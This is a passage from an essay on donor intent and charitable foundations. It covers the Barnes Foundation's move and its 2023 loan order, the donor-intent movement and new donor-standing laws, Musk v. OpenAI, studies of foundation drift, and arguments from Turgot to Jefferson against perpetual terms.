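Barnes Foundation's *FY25 Annual Report* (2025) cites "millions of visitors" since the opening. Even two million over thirteen years would be more than 150,000 a year, well over twice the old figure. The foundation still teaches, and the same report lists nearly 2,600 adult students in 70 classes over the year, 50 of them online. It has raised over $82 million towards a $100 million campaign.

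The other two sites have fared less well. D'Arcy reported that the foundation granted a thirty-year lease on its former headquarters in Merion for $100. Saint Joseph's University now uses the property and runs the horticulture programme. Ker-Feal is not generally open to the public, two decades after Ott approved a plan to make it a living museum.

### Permission to lend

In July 2023 the Orphans' Court, under a new judge, changed paragraph 10 and loosened paragraph 13. The foundation may now lend paintings from the gallery and move them temporarily into its own exhibitions.

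The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What you need to know about changes to the Barnes Foundation* (2023) describes a loan policy with thirteen conditions. The foundation may have no more than 20 paintings out on loan at once, and generally no more than two from any one room. A painting may be away for 12 months in any 24, or in special circumstances 15 in any 30, and must then return to its place. Center for Art Law's *October 2023* (2023) adds that the exhibition must make an important contribution to scholarship and the painting must be fit to travel.

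The foundation said that seeing a painting alongside different works helps students and scholars (Barnes Foundation, 2023), and the court agreed that loans would serve the founder's mission. The foundation's statement also says that Barnes "selectively made loans" in his lifetime, whereas Goldman says he almost never lent, and then only grudgingly. Either way, Barnes's own loans are poor evidence against a clause that forbade his trustees to lend after his death.

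This order is harder to defend than the 2004 decision. Nobody claimed that the foundation would fail without loans, or that lending was the least drastic way to save it. The stated justification is that loans will advance the foundation's purpose, which is similar to the looser test in the 2003 Restatement. Many changes to a founder's terms could pass that test, because trustees can usually think of something that would serve education better.

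The limits matter because most of the pictures will be in place on any given day. But an ensemble with two gaps no longer teaches what Barnes arranged it to teach, and Feudale compared the result to reading "a story with pages ripped out". Nick Tinari, a lawyer and former Barnes student, told Philanthropy Roundtable that he expects the foundation to sell gallery works next. The foundation's general counsel has denied that the request was "a slow roll of anything else". Tinari's forecast has not come true, and a sale would need a separate order. Still, the foundation once insisted it would never try to move, so its assurances deserve less weight than the wording of the decree.

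Feudale went to court again, and on 26 March 2024 the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania (2024) refused in a single sentence to hear his appeal.

In summer 2025 the foundation hung more than 50 paintings from its first floor in a temporary exhibition while workmen refinished the floors of twelve rooms. Philanthropy Roundtable understands the 20-painting limit to cover moves inside the building as well as loans, which would put this exhibition over it. The Inquirer's account applies the limit to loans alone. The paintings had to come down for the floor work, but the annual report also praises the exhibition for giving "new contexts and juxtapositions" to paintings that Barnes had arranged with great care.

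### Judging the move at each level of intent

The move departed from the written terms. The governing documents put the gallery in Lower Merion, and the trustees had to ask a judge to rewrite them. Whether the move broke Paragraph 13 is less clear, because the copied rooms satisfy it if "places" means places in an arrangement. Goldman suggests that Barnes was so meticulous that he would have banned a move outright if he had cared enough, but later gives the point little weight. That is right, because a founder who names the township and forbids new buildings has little reason to add that the gallery must not leave. A steward bound to these terms would also have had to keep the money in government bonds, and the terms gave no instruction for a foundation that was running out of money but had not yet failed.

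The foundation's stated purpose is the best argument for the move. The foundation teaches more people than it could in Merion, and its courses still include Barnes's own method. The purpose would count against the move only if "education" meant his kind of school and excluded anything like a museum. Barnes insisted on that distinction in his lifetime but didn't write it into the sentence that defines the purpose.

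Barnes's known values suggest he would have opposed the move. He fought Philadelphia's cultural leaders for decades and once called the Philadelphia Museum of Art a "House of artistic and intellectual prostitution", according to Philanthropy Daily. His bylaws barred anyone on the faculty or governing boards of the University of Pennsylvania from becoming a trustee. The rescue put his gallery on the same avenue as the museum he despised, with money raised by the city's establishment. Lincoln University, which used to nominate most of the board, nominated five of the fifteen trustees serving in 2025. The best evidence that he might have approved is his sympathy for working people, and more than 23,500 visitors came to the free family Sundays in the year to June 2025. But he limited working people's access to Saturdays, and most visitors now pay.

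What an informed Barnes would want depends on how much he learns. Goldman openly wanted the gallery to move, since he lived about an eighth of a mile from the proposed site, but he still concluded that Barnes would have resisted. If Barnes learned only that the money had run out, he would probably have sold Ker-Feal or some stored pictures first. If he also learned that every alternative had failed, he might have accepted Philadelphia, because paragraph 11 names the city in case the trust can't go on, and a copy of his own gallery is closer to his plan than a gift to somebody else's museum. So the verdict depends on whether the alternatives had failed, a question the attorney general declined to press.

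Barnes left his trustees almost no discretion. He told them what to do and, unlike Carnegie, gave them no general permission to change it. The court orders of December 2004 gave them much of the discretion he had withheld. They can now choose their own opening hours, give dinners and sell the art in the storeroom without going back to a judge.

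## The donor-intent movement: its arguments, laws and closing dates

Albert Barnes tried to bind his trustees forever with detailed written instructions. Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune running the mail-order company Sears, Roebuck, thought founders shouldn't try to do this. He told his foundation's trustees to close it within 25 years of his death. He died in 1932, and they closed it in 1948, nine years early. The donor-intent movement has admired his decision to set a deadline ever since, though not always for his reasons.

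### From Rosenwald to Olin

Rosenwald is best known for helping to build nearly 5,000 schools for Black children in the segregated American South. He required local people and education authorities to match his money. *Protecting Your Legacy* (Florino and Bass, 2020), a Philanthropy Roundtable guide for donors, reports that 36 percent of the region's Black children went to one of these schools by the time he died.

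In *The Atlantic Monthly* in 1929 and 1930, Rosenwald attacked perpetual endowments as wasteful and often harmful. Heather Higgins, who ran a New York foundation, repeats some of his examples in Philanthropy Roundtable's *Should Foundations Exist in Perpetuity?* Benjamin Franklin left money for loans to young married apprentices in Boston and Philadelphia, but the number of such apprentices dwindled. Alexander Hamilton drafted a will that set up a farm for retired sailors, and a century later the farm's land on Fifth Avenue in New York was worth about $40 million.

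Rosenwald complained that the trustees in these stories were faithfully carrying out instructions that no longer made sense. He thought donors should deal with the problems of their own time and let later generations decide about theirs.

John Olin, who made his money in chemicals and ammunition, was alarmed in the late 1960s by hostility to business at American universities, and he wanted his foundation to counter it. He decided to limit the foundation's life because he wanted people who had known him to spend the money and expected large grants over a short period to achieve more. Henry Ford II's resignation letter had strengthened his fear of what later trustees might do. James Piereson, a former president of the Olin Foundation, wrote in 2002 that Rosenwald had also greatly influenced the decision. The foundation closed in 2005, twenty-three years after Olin died.

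A closing date can guard against both trustees who obey a founder too long and trustees who stop obeying too soon. Rosenwald worried mainly about the first problem and Olin about the second, and the donor-intent movement has mostly followed Olin.

### A mostly conservative cause

Martin Morse Wooster gave the movement its standard cases in *The Great Philanthropists and the Problem of Donor Intent*, which Capital Research Center published in 1994. He returned to the subject in later editions and articles. Higgins cites the 1994 book for much of her history and recommends it to readers who want more examples of betrayed founders.

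The Roundtable printed her essay beside one by Michael Joyce, a leading figure in conservative philanthropy. Both thought that many foundations only pretended to respect their founders. Higgins argued that a perpetual foundation will drift sooner or later, because ideas change and the people who knew the founder die. She thought legal remedies mostly failed, so foundations should have limited lives. Joyce objected to any government-imposed limit. He saw the control of foundations as part of a larger cultural and ideological war that he was happy to fight.

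Wooster agreed with Joyce about the politics. In 2007 he told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the debate was "largely ideological", with conservative or libertarian donors on one side and mostly liberal or socialist executives and heirs on the other. *The Betrayal of Founders*, from the Adam Smith Institute, a British free-market think tank, says foundations moved left because of the incentives and shared culture of professional trustees. *In Defense of the Forever Foundation* calls the move of Ford, Rockefeller and Carnegie towards liberal grant-making a "blessing". The two sides largely agree that foundations moved left but disagree about whether to regret it.

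A conservative motive affects which departures people notice and count as drift, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. Florino and Bass name five founders whose intentions later trustees disregarded, and describe all five cases as moves away from right-of-centre ideals. A foundation that moved from its founder's liberal causes to conservative ones would have drifted just as much. Higgins accepts this. In her hypothetical example, a founder wants to help inner-city children and would have paid for condoms, but the trustees promote abstinence instead, which she counts as a conflict with the founder's wishes. Advocates who apply her test consistently would have to defend founders whose opinions they dislike.

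### A gift as a promise

The movement's moral argument is that a charity makes a promise when it accepts a gift on the donor's stated terms, and that it should keep that promise. Adam Meyerson, in his preface to *Protecting Your Legacy*, calls donor intent a moral issue but says he does not mean "slavish adherence to minute details".

The argument for donor intent is strongest when the terms are clear and the charity could still keep them. Philanthropy Roundtable describes a petition by NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital group, to take the names of Arnold and Marie Schwartz off a building. The couple secured the naming rights in 1979 on the understanding that they would be permanent. The hospital wants to offer the name to donors who will help pay for a $250 million renovation. Its lawyers also say that the building no longer houses the kind of care the couple supported. But nothing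 prevents the hospital from keeping the name, and it would lose only the money it could get by selling the naming rights again. When David Koch gave $100 million to a New York theatre in 2008, he avoided this problem by limiting his naming right to 50 years.

A charity's promise to a donor is harder to keep when the charity has changed. In 2021 Keturah Thunder-Haab pledged $1.5 million for a fitness centre at a Lutheran university campus in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The university shut the campus and eliminated its athletics programme in 2024. A judge let the university keep about $3 million from her, but ordered it to build the centre or return the money for it to her trust. The order enforces the words of the gift, but if the university builds the centre, few people may use it. Her estate plans to appeal.

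The premise needs some adjustment for a foundation, because trustees who join a board fifty years after the founder's death never promised the founder anything. They did accept an office with duties, which binds them to the governing instrument but not to opinions the founder left out of it. On this argument, the trustees of J. Howard Pew's Freedom Trust had to follow its mandate, while the Ford Foundation's trustees had only to consider Henry Ford's views on charity respectfully.

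### Whether broken promises deter giving

The practical argument is that people will give less if they expect charities to ignore their terms. Max Tobias, a Louisiana judge dissenting in a 2007 case against Tulane University, asked why anyone would donate if an institution did not have to honour the conditions for ever. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Protecting Donor Intent*, a survey of the law in every state, quotes him and warns that weak protection "may dampen" giving. It offers no figures, and Dale had found none when he looked into the question after the Buck case.

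The little evidence there is suggests that fear of drift changes how people give. Ostrower (2009), in *Limited Life Foundations*, interviewed people at 29 foundations about whether to close or last for ever. One interviewee's parent still gave but included a sunset, a rule that a foundation must spend its money and close by a set date or event. The interviewee said that the Ford story was a major reason for that decision. Of the 850 foundations in the survey that Ostrower used, 650 planned to last for ever, decades after the Ford quarrel became famous. This doesn't refute the argument that fear of drift deters giving, since a survey of foundations leaves out people who decided not to start one.

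Another of Ostrower's interviewees opposed compulsory closing dates. He said some people give because they want to create something permanent, and that they would not give if perpetual foundations were banned.

### Eccentric donors

Meyerson also argues that respecting donors' intentions keeps giving from becoming "homogenized and manipulated". The premise is that trustees and staff tend to have similar educations and read the same things, whereas founders are often eccentric. If professionals gradually replace founders' aims with their own, different foundations will end up funding much the same causes.

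This is a good argument for protecting unusual written terms. Few professional grant-makers starting from nothing would choose to support rural Methodist churches in North Carolina, as the Duke Endowment still does because its founder specified it. But new founders also bring unusual aims, so charity would become uniform only if drift removed such aims faster than new founders added them, and nobody in the movement has shown that it does.

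The argument also fits badly with closing dates. When a foundation closes, it stops making grants based on its founder's odd views, and Ostrower found some signs that spending everything favours conventional recipients. Foundations that must give away very large sums in their last years tend to choose big, established institutions, because small groups can't absorb the money.

### Why donors usually cannot sue

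The traditional rule leaves enforcement to the attorney general even when the donor is alive. David Wilkinson, a former attorney general of Utah, blamed this rule for much of the disregard of donors' wishes. He wrote that administrators understand perfectly well what the donor wanted but know that "they can't get caught".

An October 2002 draft of UPMIFA, the model law on charities' endowments, would have changed the rule by letting a donor sue to enforce a restriction if the gift had been worth more than $500,000, or made up more than 5 percent of the charity's assets when the suit began. The right would have ended 30 years after the last donation, when a founder's terms are usually only beginning to look old. The drafters dropped the clause from the final version.

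Under the Uniform Trust Code, a person who creates a charitable trust can sue to enforce it, and some states extend this right to heirs or people the creator names. But most gifts to charities don't create a trust, because the donor must clearly have intended one. Some courts have helped donors by treating a gift with conditions as a contract. In 2005, a California appeal court let a donor sue over a professorship in heart and chest surgery it had funded at the University of California, Los Angeles. The gift's terms said the money would pass to another medical school if UCLA broke the conditions.

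The best-known lawsuit over donor intent is *Robertson v. Princeton University*. In 1961 Charles and Marie Robertson, whose fortune came from the A&P grocery chain, gave $35 million to train Princeton graduate students for careers in government, especially in international affairs. They put the money into a separate foundation, and Princeton chose four of its seven trustees. In 2002 members of the family sued, claiming that Princeton was spending the money on other things and that too few graduates were entering government service.

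The Robertsons had standing to sue because relatives sat on the foundation's board. Those seats also gave them access to the accounts, but never enough votes to change anything. The two sides settled in December 2008, shortly before trial. Princeton kept the endowment, by then worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The settlement provided $40 million for the family's legal costs and $50 million for a new foundation to prepare students for government careers. No judge ruled on whether Princeton had broken the terms. The case shows that a donor's family can make a university pay for a long dispute if the family can afford six years of legal fees.

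### Laws that let donors sue

Five states have since given donors a clearer right to enforce endowment gifts. Faegre Drinker's *Montana Allows Donor Standing for Endowment Violations* (2025), a law firm briefing, lists Iowa (2008, when it adopted UPMIFA), Kansas (2023), Georgia and Kentucky (2024), and Montana (April 2025). North Carolina has a similar rule in its trust code.

The Montana Legislature's *Safeguarding Endowment Gifts Act* (2025) covers written endowment agreements between a donor and a charity. If the charity breaks a restriction, the donor can give it 90 days' notice and then sue, up to three years after discovering the breach. An executor, anyone the agreement names to act for the donor and, in some circumstances, a surviving spouse can also sue. The law applies to agreements signed since 1 January 1975.

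The remedies are modest. A judge can't award the donor damages or order the charity to return the money, and can only make orders consistent with the charitable purposes in the agreement, such as telling a university to spend a scholarship fund on scholarships. Charities can still ask a court to change the terms under cy près. If a charity can't fulfil a term, it must tell the donor or the donor's representative 90 days in advance and offer a close alternative.

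These limits address the worry that heirs will sue to recover the money for themselves. The most useful provision for donors may be the one that lets them name a representative to speak for them after they die. Such a representative might have pressed the Barnes trustees about alternatives to leaving Merion, which the attorney general failed to do. But the law requires a restriction in a written agreement, so it would not have helped Henry Ford's heirs.

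The Roundtable promotes a model version of the act in other states, and in 2026 it failed in three of them. The Roundtable's *Protecting Donor Privacy and Donor Intent Across the Country* attributes the failures mostly to a lack of time. In Florida the bill passed all three committees unanimously, then died on the Senate floor when the session ended. The Roundtable held back the Oklahoma bill, carried over from 2025, in favour of a study of donor-intent violations there. South Carolina's bills never got out of committee. The unanimous votes in Florida are better evidence of lawmakers' support than the introduction of the bills, which the Roundtable cites, because a bill needs only one friendly legislator to introduce it.

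### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk made the largest recent attempt by a donor to enforce a nonprofit's founding purpose. In December 2015 he helped found OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory meant to develop artificial intelligence for public benefit. He gave it about $38 million, with the last payment in September 2020. In 2019, a year after he left the board, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary and moved its staff and nearly all its intellectual property there. Musk sued in August 2024 for breach of a charitable trust, among other claims.

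The first question in the case was whether Musk's gifts to OpenAI had created a trust. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor, told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract has no more control over a nonprofit than a parent has over a grown child's career. That comparison fits an unconditional gift, but Musk claimed that he had attached two conditions, that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and that it would publish its technology openly.

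In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the case go to trial (FindLaw, *Musk v. Altman*, 2026). She held that under California law a donor who creates a charitable trust can sue to enforce it. OpenAI argued that Musk had given up that right because most of his money had passed through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a sponsoring charity that legally owns the money and takes the donor's advice on where to send it. The judge disagreed, partly because ruling otherwise would leave many charitable trusts without anyone to enforce them. She left the question of whether Musk had attached his two conditions for trial.

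The trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI never settled whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of evidence, a nine-member advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jurors took less than two hours and stopped at the first question on the verdict form.

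Evidence in the January order helps to explain the result. In August 2018 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sent Musk draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary. In September 2020, almost four years before he sued, Musk publicly complained that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft", its main investor. Musk replied that the change was gradual and that he had not understood its full extent until 2023.

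Musk had his own interests at stake, since he owned a competing AI company and had once proposed attaching OpenAI to his company Tesla. Still, any donor would face the same difficulty. Because drift is usually gradual, a donor who sues at the first sign of it may have little evidence, while one who waits for an obvious breach may run out of time. Montana's deadline of three years from discovery would raise the same problem.

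Musk said he would appeal and that the ruling set a precedent "to loot charities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. But a dismissal for lateness doesn't decide whether a nonprofit may abandon its purpose. If other judges follow the January ruling on standing, it would help donors who sue in time.

### What founders can do in advance

Since lawsuits are slow and uncertain, the movement mostly advises founders to protect their intentions before they die. Florino and Bass recommend a clear mission statement and carefully chosen trustees. Their model of a founder who wanted permanence is James Buchanan Duke, who made his fortune in tobacco and electricity. His 1924 indenture limited the Duke Endowment to the two Carolinas and to hospitals, orphans, rural Methodist churches and four colleges. It set the percentage for each and explained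 why he had chosen them. The trustees still read all of it aloud once a year.

A century after its founding, the Duke Endowment still gives to the categories Duke chose, in largely the same proportions. Its trustees have replaced grants to orphanages with support for foster care and adoption, which fits Duke's stated aim of helping "those who are most unable to help themselves". It is the best example in the movement's literature of a perpetual foundation that has stayed close to its founder. Duke's choice of causes, whether lucky or shrewd, also helped, because hospitals, colleges and churches still exist. A founder who chose tuberculosis sanatoriums with equal care would have left the trustees a much harder job.

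A mission statement works only if the trustees follow it. The Freedom Trust's mandate was as clear as anything in Duke's indenture. But by 1991, twenty years after J. Howard Pew's death, the Pew trusts had ended nearly all their conservative grants, according to a magazine article that Florino and Bass quote.

Some founders require a supermajority, such as seven votes out of nine, before the board can change the foundation's purpose. Three loyal trustees can then block a change. But the board chooses its own successors, so the rule protects the founder's intent only while at least three trustees want to uphold it. The rule also covers only formal amendments, so trustees who want to support different causes can often leave the purpose as written and interpret it broadly. If the rule is badly drafted, a simple majority may be able to repeal the supermajority requirement and then change the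 purpose.

Choosing trustees personally works well for one generation. After that, the founder depends on descendants or on people chosen by strangers. One founder in Ostrower's interviews had wanted a permanent foundation, but his children were not interested in his causes, so he decided to close it. Higgins notes that John D. Rockefeller's son, who ran the Rockefeller Foundation, had different views from his father.

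Trustees can also put their own interests first. The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes a 2007 exposé in *The New York Times* about orphan trusts, which no longer have a founder or family to watch over them. Their trustees often gave the money to charities they preferred. Trustees of the Bishop Trust in Hawaii paid themselves nearly $1 million a year each, until the tax authorities threatened to revoke the trust's tax exemption if they stayed.

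Philanthropy Roundtable concedes that none of these precautions is foolproof and that there is "no firm legal barrier to significant drift" in a perpetual foundation, so many in the movement recommend setting a closing date.

A sunset can also fail. Ostrower found a few cases in which trustees had looked for ways to avoid one. One trustee proposed closing the foundation on schedule and moving its assets into a new one that his family would control, reasoning that the founder would have explicitly forbidden this if he had minded. Trustees elsewhere looked for legal ways to stay open because they feared for the small charities they supported, but found none. Another founder ordered his foundation to close but also set a spending formula that would have left nearly all the money to give away on the last day.

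A closing date also limits what a foundation can do. John Hunting gave his Beldon Fund, which supported environmental causes, ten years to spend more than $100 million. The fund became much more influential than its size would normally have allowed. But it stopped its early work on global warming because its staff and trustees thought they could achieve little in the time they had.

Some foundations that close give endowments to universities or other charities, which can also drift. One of Ostrower's interviewees described a foundation as only a "skin" around its people and resources, which could pass part of its investments to a university when it closed. The donor would then need to worry about drift at the university, the kind of institution the movement complains about most.

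### What the studies found

Ostrower, now at the University of Texas, has done the most to compare foundations that plan to close with those that plan to last. Her 2009 study used a 2003 survey by the Urban Institute, a Washington research centre, of 850 private foundations with staff, 70 of which planned to close. The Atlantic Philanthropies, which was itself spending all its money and closing, paid for the study.

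Among foundations whose donor had died, 91 percent of those planning to close said that following the donor's wishes was very important to being effective, compared with 65 percent of perpetual foundations. The gap remained after Ostrower adjusted for the foundations' size and age.

Among foundations without a living donor, 58 percent of those planning to close said the donor's interests were a very important criterion in their recent grants, compared with 37 percent of perpetual foundations. But *Perpetuity or Spend-Down* (Ostrower 2016) reports that the difference in practice disappeared after accounting for the foundation's age and whether the donor was alive. Foundations that planned to close also resembled the rest in most other practices, and size was a better guide to how foundations worked than planned lifespan.

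This weakens the claim that a closing date makes trustees more faithful from day to day. It does less to weaken Olin's argument that foundations forget their founders as they get older and that a closing date stops them from getting old. In the survey, the median age of the closing foundations was 19, against 36 for the perpetual ones. Comparing foundations of the same age therefore leaves out much of the benefit that Olin expected from a closing date.

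The sample is also small. Half of the 70 closing foundations had a living donor, so only about 35 can be used to compare practice after a donor's death, and the study could easily have missed a real difference. All the answers were self-reported, and a foundation that says it follows its donor may be mistaken about what the donor wanted. In Ostrower's later interviews, some trustees said they were closing out of loyalty to the donor, even though the donor had left no instructions. Ostrower concludes that a planned lifespan reflects the attitudes of the people in charge more than it shapes what they do.

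*The Quick Spending and the Dead* (Galle, 2021) comes closest to measuring drift. Galle, a law professor at Georgetown University, combined data on foundations' donors with a large archive of tax returns. He found that when a foundation's last living donor dies, its administrative costs rise by about 12 percent relative to its grants, and the share of its assets that it spends each year falls by about 7 percent. If both changes are proportional, a foundation that had spent $10 on administration for every $100 in grants would now spend $11.20, and one that had paid out 6 percent of its assets each year would now pay out about 5.6 percent.

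Capital Research Center reads this as proof that foundation staff indulge themselves once the donor is no longer watching. Galle argues that the donor's death causes the changes, and the timing supports him. But some of the changes may have innocent explanations. If a founder reviewed applications without pay, for example, the foundation may have to hire someone to do that work after the founder dies. The figures also don't show whether the grants still go to the founder's causes. A foundation could become slower and more expensive while following its indenture exactly.

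There is evidence that foundations behave differently once their donors die, but nobody seems to have measured how often they abandon their founders' purposes. The movement has relied on a few famous cases, which are weaker evidence than they look. By Florino and Bass's own account of their five founders, the Fords, MacArthur and Carnegie left their trustees free to choose, and Rockefeller asked only for the well-being of mankind. Of the five, only Pew wrote down what he wanted in terms that trustees could clearly break.

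Rockefeller deliberately gave his foundation a broad purpose. His lawyer, Starr Murphy, argued that living men should control charitable money and would always be wiser than a man long dead. It is therefore odd to list the foundation among those that betrayed their founders.

Famous cases of drift also come from very large, well-known foundations, because journalists and historians write about those. A small Ohio foundation that has paid for the same nursing scholarships since 1950 is unlikely to be the subject of a book, and few people would notice if it stopped paying for them. The famous cases show that drift can happen, but not how common it is.

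A better study would take a random sample of old foundations with narrow written purposes and compare their grants with those purposes. Much of the material is public, since American private foundations have to list their grants in their annual tax returns.

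## The case against obeying the dead

If a study of old foundations showed that drift is common, that would trouble only people who think trustees should obey a dead founder. Critics have long denied that they should, arguing that the terms a founder sets go out of date, that the dead have no right to bind people who never agreed, and that a democracy shouldn't subsidise private power that voters can't remove. Rosenwald's 1929 attack on perpetual endowments repeated an argument that was already more than 170 years old.

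### Leper hospitals without lepers

Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot, who later ran France's finances, wrote the article on foundations for the *Encyclopédie*, the French reference work of the Enlightenment. *Turgot, the Fondations and the question of social needs* dates the article to 1757 and notes that he judged foundations only by their usefulness to the public. He was thinking more of endowed hospitals and religious houses than of grant-makers, but his reasoning applies to any fund with fixed terms.

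Turgot's *Foundation*, in the English text of *Encyclopedic Liberty*, starts with the founder's ignorance. Turgot argues that even a founder with pure motives can rarely tell what an institution will do in the long run. Some refuges for "repentant women" admitted only those who could prove they had led a debauched life. The rule kept the money for its intended use, but the refuges did nothing about what led women into that life. He also claims, citing only travellers' reports, that free food had made poverty worse in Spain and parts of Italy.

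Next he argued that even if the founder had chosen well, the people who later run the foundation will not share the founder's zeal, because habit dulls any feeling. A visitor to a hospital ward is horrified, while the attendants chat over the groans of the sick. The foundation's income is also guaranteed, so they don't have to earn it. Inspectors don't solve this, since they grow idle too, and somebody would have to inspect them.

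Finally, he argued that even if the founder solved that problem, the foundation's permanence would do harm by itself, because society's needs change. Europe was still covered with leper hospitals, he wrote, although leprosy had almost disappeared. Such places survive because some people live off them and because closing one takes so long.

Turgot therefore expected foundations to drift and thought they would do harm even without drifting. He concluded that governments could redirect old endowments or abolish them, because "public utility is the supreme law". For most local needs he preferred groups of living subscribers, who would stop paying if anyone misused the money or the need went away.

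Courts can now do some of what he wanted, since a leper hospital's fund would clearly qualify for cy près. But a merely poor use of money can continue forever, as the San Francisco Foundation discovered in the Buck case.

One reply is that somebody has to decide what is useful, and Turgot mostly left this to the government. In 1794 France's revolutionary government nationalised the property of the country's hospitals, and about two years later it was returning what it had not sold. Subscribers pose a different problem because they can lose interest while people are still ill.

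The English philosopher John Stuart Mill accepted much of Turgot's case but still saw a use for endowments. In *Corporation and Church Property* (1833) he argued that a founder's directions should bind only for as far ahead as a person can reasonably be expected to foresee, after which the state could put the money to better use. His 1869 article "Endowments" defended new endowments against people who wanted to leave education to the market. He thought that progress needs variety and that an endowment can pay for teaching that parents wouldn't buy and a government wouldn't fund.

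The Spectator's *Mr Mill on Endowments* predicted that the "caution and moderation" of Mill's language would help a bill on endowed schools then before Parliament. The bill became law that year and let commissioners rewrite the terms of old school endowments.

Sir Arthur Hobhouse, a lawyer and one of those commissioners, went further. His 1880 collection of addresses, *The dead hand*, ends with one on adjusting charitable endowments to "the needs of the times". In his best point, which Philanthropy Roundtable quotes, he asked what we can expect from "the easy and self-complacent spirit of the ordinary testator" if the plans of the noblest founders turn out badly. The law has to treat wise and vain founders alike, so pointing to a few wise ones is a weak defence of perpetual terms.

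The Spectator's *The Dead Hand* suggests that he may have overstated his case, but approves of his answer to the fear that reform would deter giving. He argued that the Reformation began by seizing endowments and ended with many new ones.

All three writers' arguments are stronger against fixed terms than against endowments. The objection that founders can't foresee the future mostly doesn't apply to Carnegie's letter, which let his trustees change causes whenever they thought it necessary.

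### Franklin's two hundred years

Benjamin Franklin was a better planner than most founders, so his loan funds are a good test of Turgot's claim. In his will of July 1788 he left £2,000 to improve Philadelphia's Schuylkill River. Eleven months later he added a codicil that cancelled this gift and divided the money equally between Boston, where he was born, and Philadelphia, where he had made his career. He died in April 1790.

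Loans from two friends had set Franklin up as a printer, and he wanted to help others the same way. Each city was to lend its £1,000 at 5 percent interest, in loans of £15 to £60, to married craftsmen under twenty-five who had completed an apprenticeship there. Each borrower needed two respectable citizens as guarantors and had to repay a tenth of the principal every year. The managers would then lend the repayments out again.

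At 5 percent, compounded yearly, money grows about 131 times in a century. Franklin therefore expected each £1,000 fund to reach £131,000. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and keep lending the other £31,000, which he expected to grow to £4,061,000 after another hundred years. He left £1,061,000 of this to the city and £3 million to the state, and set no further conditions, "not presuming to carry my Views farther". *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts, 1960) records that his executors paid Boston $4,444.44. At that exchange rate, he forecast about $582,000 after one century and $18 million after two.

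The loans were popular at first. Appalachian State University's *Additional Info on Problems in Boston and Philadelphia* reports that twenty-two men in fourteen trades applied in the first month. Charles Wells, a bricklayer, borrowed $100 in 1808 and became mayor of Boston in 1831. But factories were replacing workshops, and fewer young men served apprenticeships or planned to set up on their own. Less than 6 percent of Boston's fund was on loan to craftsmen by 1836, and less than 1 percent by 1866. Boston's managers made no such loans after 1886.

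Franklin foresaw that the fund might one day grow too large for Boston's borrowers, and told the managers to lend the extra to neighbouring towns. It didn't occur to him that the kind of borrower he had in mind might disappear everywhere.

| | Franklin's forecast for each city | Boston | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 100 years | $582,000 | about $391,000 | about $100,000 |
| After 200 years | $18 million | $4.6 million | $2 million |

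Boston's figure for the first century comes from the same Appalachian State account, and Philadelphia's from Schwartz's *Ben Franklin's Gift that Keeps on Giving* (2009). Boston fell a third short because its money earned about 4.6 percent a year, slightly below the forecast rate, and the difference compounded for a hundred years. Its remaining share, about $102,000 in 1894, then grew at about 4 percent a year. *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue*, Yenawine's 1995 history dissertation, puts the two funds' combined value in 1991 at $6.5 million, against a forecast of $36 million.

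The cities had started with the same sum and the same rules. *Franklin invents $6.5 million squabble* (Butterfield, 1990) quotes the historian Whitfield Bell, who attributed Boston's lead to wiser investment. *The Tale of Two Trusts* (Carosa, 2017) repeats a Boston banker's explanation, "keeping the politicians out". The banker was at best half right, since Boston's aldermen helped run the fund until 1904. But from 1827 the managers kept most of the money with an insurance company, which paid interest whether or not any craftsmen wanted loans.

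Philadelphia's managers collected their debts badly. Appalachian State University's *Philadelphia and Boston During the Early Times* includes a nineteenth-century account that blames "a remarkable want of fidelity". The managers had let many loan agreements become too old to enforce and had been slow to pursue the guarantors. Schwartz adds that officials diverted money from the fund to cover the city's debts. Boston probably did better in part because it relied less on the loans Franklin wanted.

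Boston's lead later shrank, though. Carosa puts its fund at five times the size of Philadelphia's around 1940, but only a little over twice the size by 1990, so Philadelphia's money must have grown more than twice as much over those fifty years. One possible reason is that Boston had gone back to lending. When the trust ended, three-quarters of its fund was out on loan, and Nealon (1993), in a report for *The Boston Globe*, describes recent loans to medical students. Cheap loans help borrowers but slow the fund's growth, and Franklin's forecast did not account for this conflict.

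### The earth belongs to the living

Eleven weeks after Franklin signed his codicil, Thomas Jefferson wrote a letter whose argument would have voided most of it. *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* starts from the principle that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they have the right to use it and enjoy what it produces without owning it outright. When a man dies, Jefferson argued, his land goes back to society. His heirs may receive it, but only because the law gives it to them, and he has no natural right to attach debts to it. Jefferson applied the same reasoning to a whole generation and concluded that no generation can pass its debts to the next.

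He then used a French table of deaths to calculate how long a generation lasts. He found that half of the adults alive on a given day would be dead in eighteen years and eight months, which he rounded to nineteen years. After that, most of the people who had agreed to a decision are dead. He concluded that every debt, law and constitution should expire after nineteen years, and that enforcing one for longer is an act of "force, and not of right".

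Jefferson named gifts of land to churches, hospitals and colleges among the things a living nation could change. He wrote that an earlier legislature could allow such gifts "for their own time, but no longer". This rules out terms that continue when nobody living has chosen them, but an institution could still last for centuries if each generation chose to keep it.

Jefferson argued that a law the living can repeal is not equivalent to one that lapses, because factions, bribery and unequal representation make repeal difficult. A defender of perpetual gifts might reply that the living can already change old terms through the courts, but the same reasoning applies there. Jefferson's argument therefore counts against any gift that is hard to alter, as well as gifts that nobody can alter.

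Boston's fund partly supports him. In 1958 the Massachusetts legislature voted to end the trust early and give the money to a technical school, which the managers had built with the first century's share and still ran. The city council and mayor agreed. The managers told the court that no version of Franklin's loan plan was still workable. In 1960 the court refused to end the trust, because it found that Franklin had also meant to make a gift to the city and state after two hundred years.

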